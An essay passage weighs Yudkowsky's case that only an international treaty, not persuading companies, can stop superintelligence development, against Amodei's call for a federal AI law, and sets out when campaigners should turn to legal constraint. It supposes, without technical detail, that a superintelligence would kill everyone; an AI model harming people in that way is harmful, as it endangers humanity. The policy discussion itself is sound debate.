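In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that persuading individual companies would not prevent a catastrophe even if it were easy. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, he writes, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI altogether, its researchers would join other companies, and the chip-maker Nvidia would sell its chips to somebody else. In terms of the decision rule, a rival is, in his view, always certain to proceed and just as dangerous.

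He contrasts this with coal, where partial success is worth something because closing one power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. He thinks stopping 5% of AI research would save nobody, because a superintelligence built slightly later would still kill everyone. He therefore wants a treaty that puts the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Governments would enforce it everywhere and, as a last resort, destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons.

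Yudkowsky condemns violence by individuals for the same reason. An attack on one executive would leave the rest of the industry running and turn the public against the attacker's cause. The force behind a law is different because people can avoid it by learning and following the rules. A commenter on the essay objects that this depends on the state, since some governments use force unpredictably and ignore their own rules.

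The essay is most persuasive about a company that stops alone and expects to inspire others, and weaker on the value of extra time. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, thinks an extra year or two spent on making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, even a partial slowdown helps, but if the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, a delay helps only if governments use it to agree on a ban.

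Either way, somebody has to persuade the governments. When some politicians asked Yudkowsky about a national ban on new data centres, he replied that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting the chips to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect.

The two most important governments were not persuaded in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". A treaty also needs governments that want to keep it, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. So choosing between law and persuasion partly means choosing whom to persuade. A minister has to worry about rival countries, though not about a rival company taking over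 her work.

Amodei now agrees that voluntary action is not enough. In his second essay, he calls for a federal law with compulsory testing, evaluators inside the companies and a regulator that can block a dangerous release. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He and Yudkowsky still disagree about what the law should forbid, since Amodei wants to build superintelligence carefully and Yudkowsky wants nobody to build it.

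### When to turn to the law

When to stop relying on an actor's consent depends mainly on how dangerous it is to wait. If a project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the risk over a year of talks is about 11%. If the monthly chance is 0.01%, the risk over the year is about 0.1%, and continuing to talk is much easier to defend.

Outsiders should ask for lawful constraint at once if the actor wants the harm, or if the next step could kill many people and nobody could undo it. In other cases, any of these is a good reason to move on:

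- the actor has refused a specific request, or let an agreed deadline pass;
- it has broken a promise and paid nothing for it;
- it will not let anyone outside check its claims;
- it accepts the danger but says that it cannot stop unless a rule also binds its rivals.

In the last case, the actor may be an ally. A company that says it wants a law can support a particular bill, give evidence for it and stop paying lobbyists to weaken it.

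Laws take a long time to pass, so campaigners should begin work on them before persuasion has failed. If a law takes two years and nobody starts drafting it until a year of talks has collapsed, the danger goes unregulated for three. Talks can continue during the drafting, and a voluntary delay is most valuable when legislators use the time to work on the law. Existing powers, such as court orders, export controls or police searches, may be quicker. The suitable power depends on the actor. For a government, it may be sanctions or an inspection under a treaty it has already signed.

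It also helps to decide what would count as failure before anyone has an interest in explaining it away. For the AI companies, several dates in the next few months can serve as checkpoints. The accord's auditors should be in place by 31 December and its minimum standards by the end of January. Anthropic should also have decided by the end of January whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. The government's new AI task force is due to report in early February. If the auditors have published nothing by the spring and no company has changed a release because of them, legislators will have little reason to wait for another promise.
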